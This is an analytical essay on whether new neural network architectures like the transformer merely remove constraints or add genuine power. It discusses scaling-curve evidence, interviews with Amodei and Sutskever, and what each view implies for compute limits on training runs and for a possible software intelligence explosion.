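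These results make the equal-loss test harder to interpret. An LSTM that matches a transformer's loss will usually also differ from it in size and training length, and Liu and colleagues showed that such differences can affect abilities even when the architecture is the same. A gap in abilities at equal loss is therefore convincing evidence about the architecture only if there is also a specific reason to expect that gap.

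The recall experiments meet this condition, because Mamba's fixed-size memory gives a reason to expect it to have trouble looking up numbers in a phone book despite its good perplexity. Most other gaps, such as the low scores of some ParaRNN models on elementary science questions, have no such explanation.

Among Lee and colleagues' story models, an LSTM and a convolutional network had similar losses but differed considerably in how much they benefited from extra context. The best LSTM runs had also beaten the best runs of this convolutional network on all the earlier tasks. Neither model has attention, so attention can't explain the difference. It might arise because the convolutional network can't use anything outside a fixed window.

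### Whether different networks end up alike

If prediction determines what a network learns, different architectures should also represent the world in similar ways. Peters and colleagues found signs of this in 2018 when they compared LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network. In all of them, the lowest level mainly encoded the forms of words, the next layers encoded local grammar, and the upper layers encoded longer-range relations, such as which noun a pronoun refers to.

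In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose the much broader hypothesis that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind the data, even if one network trains on images and another on text. To compare two networks, they take an item, find the items that each network places closest to it, and count how many of these neighbors the networks share. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones represented images more similarly. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models when the language models processed captions and the vision models processed the matching images.

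This fits the constraint view well, because it suggests that the data largely determine the result and that an architecture only affects how quickly a network reaches it. But the similarity between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The language models were also all transformers, so the comparison doesn't show whether an LSTM would develop similar representations.

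Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that common measures of similarity rise with network width and depth, even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items are close neighbors, the kind of similarity that Huh and colleagues had measured.

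Similar representations also don't guarantee similar abilities. Two networks may both place "Dursley" near other surnames, while only one can look back 3,000 tokens to check which Dursley the text mentioned. Measures of representational similarity compare how networks arrange items, so they can miss the best-supported difference between transformers and recurrent networks, which is how they retrieve earlier text.

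## What the two readings imply for future progress

If architectures only remove constraints, compute and data determine the pace of progress. A new design then works like a larger compute budget and brings forward results that labs would have reached anyway. If architectures add power, a missing idea could keep some ability out of reach however much labs spend, and progress could jump once somebody finds that idea.

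If the compute of leading training runs grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, an invention that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 brings progress forward by about 1.6 years, and one that cuts it by a factor of 100 brings it forward by about 3.3 years. After that, progress continues at its old pace.

### Another advance like the transformer

In the 2023 interview *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked Amodei whether another advance on the scale of the transformer was coming. Amodei thought it was possible, because models might still lack an efficient way to represent or handle something. But he said progress was already so fast that such an advance would only speed it up, and "probably not by that much".

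That makes sense for an advance that cuts the compute needed by a fixed factor, but the transformer's saving seems to have grown with compute. On the fitted curves, increasing a modern transformer's compute 4.1-fold brings the same improvement as increasing an LSTM's compute 7.1-fold (4.1 to the power of 1.388). Progress that would take ten years with LSTMs would take about seven with transformers. If those exponents are right, a second advance of this kind would speed up the trend for as long as compute kept growing.

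The curves also suggest how long the lack of a good architecture could delay progress. At the 2023 compute frontier, they imply that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match an early transformer when both are scaled well, which is five years of growth in compute. The delay might have been longer, since investors might not have funded five more years of growth if the models had been disappointing. An obstacle that more compute could overcome can therefore still block progress, because funding for compute depends partly on results.

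### The case that an idea is missing

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He thinks a hundred times more compute would make models different but wouldn't transform everything, and the supply of training text is finite. He expects AI companies to earn enormous revenues even if their progress stalls. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years.

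His main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practices for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. He says the models' resemblance to the first student might explain why they do well on hard tests and then make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

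Sutskever also discusses an argument he attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, that people learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution could explain this, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement. But it can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, since both are too recent. Sutskever concludes that people may have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too. He concedes that giving it to machines would be harder if neurons do more computation than researchers think.

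Sutskever holds the constraint view of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but says that anything done with them can also be done without them, only more slowly. By contrast, he thinks that reliable generalization depends on something nobody yet knows how to build.

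In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed that machines should learn a model of how the world works and use it to plan. He argued that scaling up current methods would not be enough. François Chollet, another critic, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. By that definition, a high score reached through enormous amounts of practice is weak evidence of intelligence.

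In Chollet's test, ARC, a solver must infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids. Early language models did very badly on it, but models that write out their reasoning have since solved most of the original puzzles. This supports the constraint view, because the improvement required more training and longer chains of thought but no publicly known successor to the transformer. Some of these models were trained on the published training puzzles, so their scores are weaker evidence of how efficiently they learn.

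In early 2026, Amodei gave Patel more direct evidence of practical progress in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, which tests computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He estimated that coding models made work about 15% to 20% faster overall, up from 5% six months earlier. Patel objected that experienced developers in one study had felt more productive with AI tools but had been about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable.

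Anthropic has since gone further, warning in the amended filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #193*. The company is judging its own work, but its warning doesn't suggest that current methods have stopped improving. The warning doesn't refute Sutskever either, because he expected these methods to keep improving for a while, and his forecast runs from about 2030 to 2045.

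### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A missing idea may be hard to recognize even after somebody has had it. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the standard one to reach the same performance at 10¹⁸ operations, but its efficiency relative to the standard design grows as C^0.2, where C is training compute. The two designs break even at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A lab that tested the new design only at 10¹⁸ operations would reject it, even though it is 20 times as efficient as the standard one at 10²⁶, roughly the scale of current training runs.

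How well an innovation works in small models may not predict how well it works in large ones. An Epoch AI newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The newsletter also suggests that training on human feedback and training to reason might have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although both became very important in larger models.

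Researchers can guard against both errors by testing a design at several sizes and comparing the slopes. But in the LSTM experiments, a difference of 0.03 in loss at the largest size corresponded to a fivefold difference in the gain at 10²² operations, so researchers could miss a very valuable idea because of slightly poor tuning.

Sutskever thinks good ideas don't take much compute to demonstrate. AlexNet used two GPUs, he says, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only as people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and asked how a smaller lab could tell the next transformer from an idea that would fail. Sutskever agreed about the history, but replied that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had more compute for research than people assumed, because its rivals use much of theirs to serve customers.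 He added that showing that a really different approach works doesn't require the largest possible scale.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has still sought more compute. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it can now use one of Nvidia's newest computing platforms. Nvidia also invested $5 billion, bringing the company's total funding to $8 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted by Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* *The Economist* counted 29 such research start-ups, founded within two years, that had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. This funding shows that investors are willing to bet that important ideas are missing, but it is not evidence that they are right.

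Scale-dependent improvements favor developers with the most compute. If a design's gain grows with compute as C^0.388, as the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM did, a lab with 100 times as much compute as its rival gets about six times as large a gain from the same published idea. Large labs can also run more experiments to check their ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out.

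But growing compute also makes these improvements easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a very bad implementation might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so researchers would almost certainly notice the gain. In the invented example above, a version that wasted three-quarters of its compute would still look five times as efficient as the standard design at 10²⁶ operations. More compute can partly make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising.

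### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

Past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve if compute stopped growing. Forethought cites a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and the actual growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. These totals probably come from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

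This matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research keep building better successors without more chips. Whether that process speeds up or dies out depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces. Epoch AI expresses this as a number r, where doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. The process speeds up when r is above 1. With r at 1.5, doubling the research makes models 2.8 times as efficient, which supplies more than enough extra AI labor for the next doubling.

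Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. The newsletter's author argues that they contain two errors with opposite effects. The estimates assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but his own guess is tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50, and using a higher figure raises r. They also credit research with gains that came from training larger models, and correcting that lowers r. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than before, but he doesn't rule it out.

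Forethought explains how scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements worth finding, the number available at past levels is a poor guide to the number available at the next. AI systems that took over research after training runs had reached 10³² operations might find many improvements that are of no use at 10²⁷. This leaves more room for added power than past progress suggests, but nobody can estimate how much.

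Both arguments are better supported for text prediction than for later stages of training. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning with checkable answers probably depends on scale too, because a weak model rarely succeeds and so gives training little to reward. However, it knows of no clean measurement of this. Improvements in data may follow a different pattern. Epoch AI suggests that better practice environments alone might sustain fast progress without larger training runs. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering text helps small models but becomes harmful with enough compute, which is the reverse of the transformer's pattern.

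### Limits on training runs

Some proposals for slowing the development of dangerous AI would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one, a draft international agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ operations. According to the draft, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with the original methods. The draft would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, though it describes such a ban as normally a bad idea.

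If most past gains came from growing compute, the limit would hold for longer. With a doubling time of 13 months, five years of progress would amount to a factor of about 25 instead of 243. Even 25 may be too high, because that doubling time includes the gain from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a limit on training runs would be more effective than people had thought, and that there would be less need to restrict research.

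The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. The AI 2040 proposal, for example, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² in 2035. An idea whose gain grows as C^0.2 would become 16 times as valuable over that range. Forethought expects that researchers would eventually find such ideas because they would become so obvious.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, seems to disagree about the limits. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He then estimated how much compute the original papers had used:

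| Innovation | Total operations in the paper | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which splits training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even if no project could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations. Some of these were faster ways to compute the same function, so their developers didn't have to train a model to prove they worked. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

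However, he counted only the experiments reported in the original papers. He left out failed attempts and the larger experiments that later confirmed an idea's value, where scale-dependent improvements require the most compute. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used also rose 2.53-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028.

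Barnett's result is mostly compatible with Forethought's, because inventing something takes much less compute than getting the full benefit from it. Researchers could have invented the transformer under a strict compute limit, but the same limit would have prevented them from using it at the scales where it helps most. Better data is a larger problem for Forethought's argument. In the 2026 experiment with seven recipes and seven datasets, changing the data produced a 12-fold gain at only 10¹⁹ operations, so a limit on training runs would not have prevented it.

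### Whether the obstacles will run out

No architecture can bring the loss from predicting a fixed body of text below the irreducible loss, which limits what removing obstacles can achieve. On the fitted curves, a modern transformer trained with 10²⁶ operations has a loss about 0.33 above that level, so a better architecture could lower it by at most that amount. No such limit is known for reinforcement learning, where the goal is to solve problems.

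The list of obstacles can grow. The transformer removed one that slowed training, but it created another by giving up the LSTM's ability to track a changing state. Other obstacles matter only when models reach a certain size, such as the need to split a model across thousands of chips when it is too large for one.

People can describe any advance afterward as the removal of an obstacle. Amodei said in 2023 that when compute is blocked, "you don't understand that it's being blocked until you need to free it up". People can therefore use the constraint view to predict progress only if they name the obstacle beforehand and say how it could be removed. Bahdanau and colleagues did this when they blamed poor translations on the fixed-size vector, and so did Vaswani and colleagues when they blamed slow training on sequential computation.

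Very long context comes closest to this standard among the obstacles people name today. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that nothing prevents longer contexts from working, and that labs only have to train on longer texts and find the memory to serve them. Patel pointed out that contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed roughly there since. He added that users report worse results when contexts get much longer. Amodei suggested that this happens when a model is trained on shorter texts than it later has to handle.

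The memory required is large but not absurd. The 8-billion-parameter transformer that Waleffe and colleagues trained stores half a megabyte per token, so a text of 100 million tokens would take up 52 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 650 A100 chips. Their hybrid with four attention layers would need about 20 chips. If models with contexts this long still used distant text badly after suitable training, Amodei's diagnosis would be wrong.

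Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work, is harder to classify. Patel gave the example of a video editor, who spends months learning what Patel and his audience like. Amodei thinks a model may get much the same benefit from reading a long context. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that this supports his point, since a model that reads the whole codebase gets at once what a person would take months to learn.

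Amodei also said that his company might solve continual learning within a year or two, and that AI could transform the economy even without it. Any of these outcomes would be consistent with his general view. But he made one forecast that people can check. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years an AI will edit video as well as a person with six months' experience on the job.

Amodei and Sutskever agree that models learn much less efficiently from data than people do. Amodei estimated in 2023 that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by age 18, while models were trained on hundreds of billions to trillions. In 2026 he suggested that training is partly a substitute for evolution, since a model starts from random weights and a brain doesn't. He doubts that this inefficiency matters, while Sutskever considers it part of the central problem.

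Which reading is right may depend on the task. When people can collect or generate plenty of examples, a more sample-efficient method would only make training cheaper. But a new scientific field or an unusual job may offer only a few hundred examples, and more compute can't create more real ones. In those cases, a method that learned as efficiently as a person would give models an ability they could not otherwise have, unless skills learned from other tasks carried over well enough.
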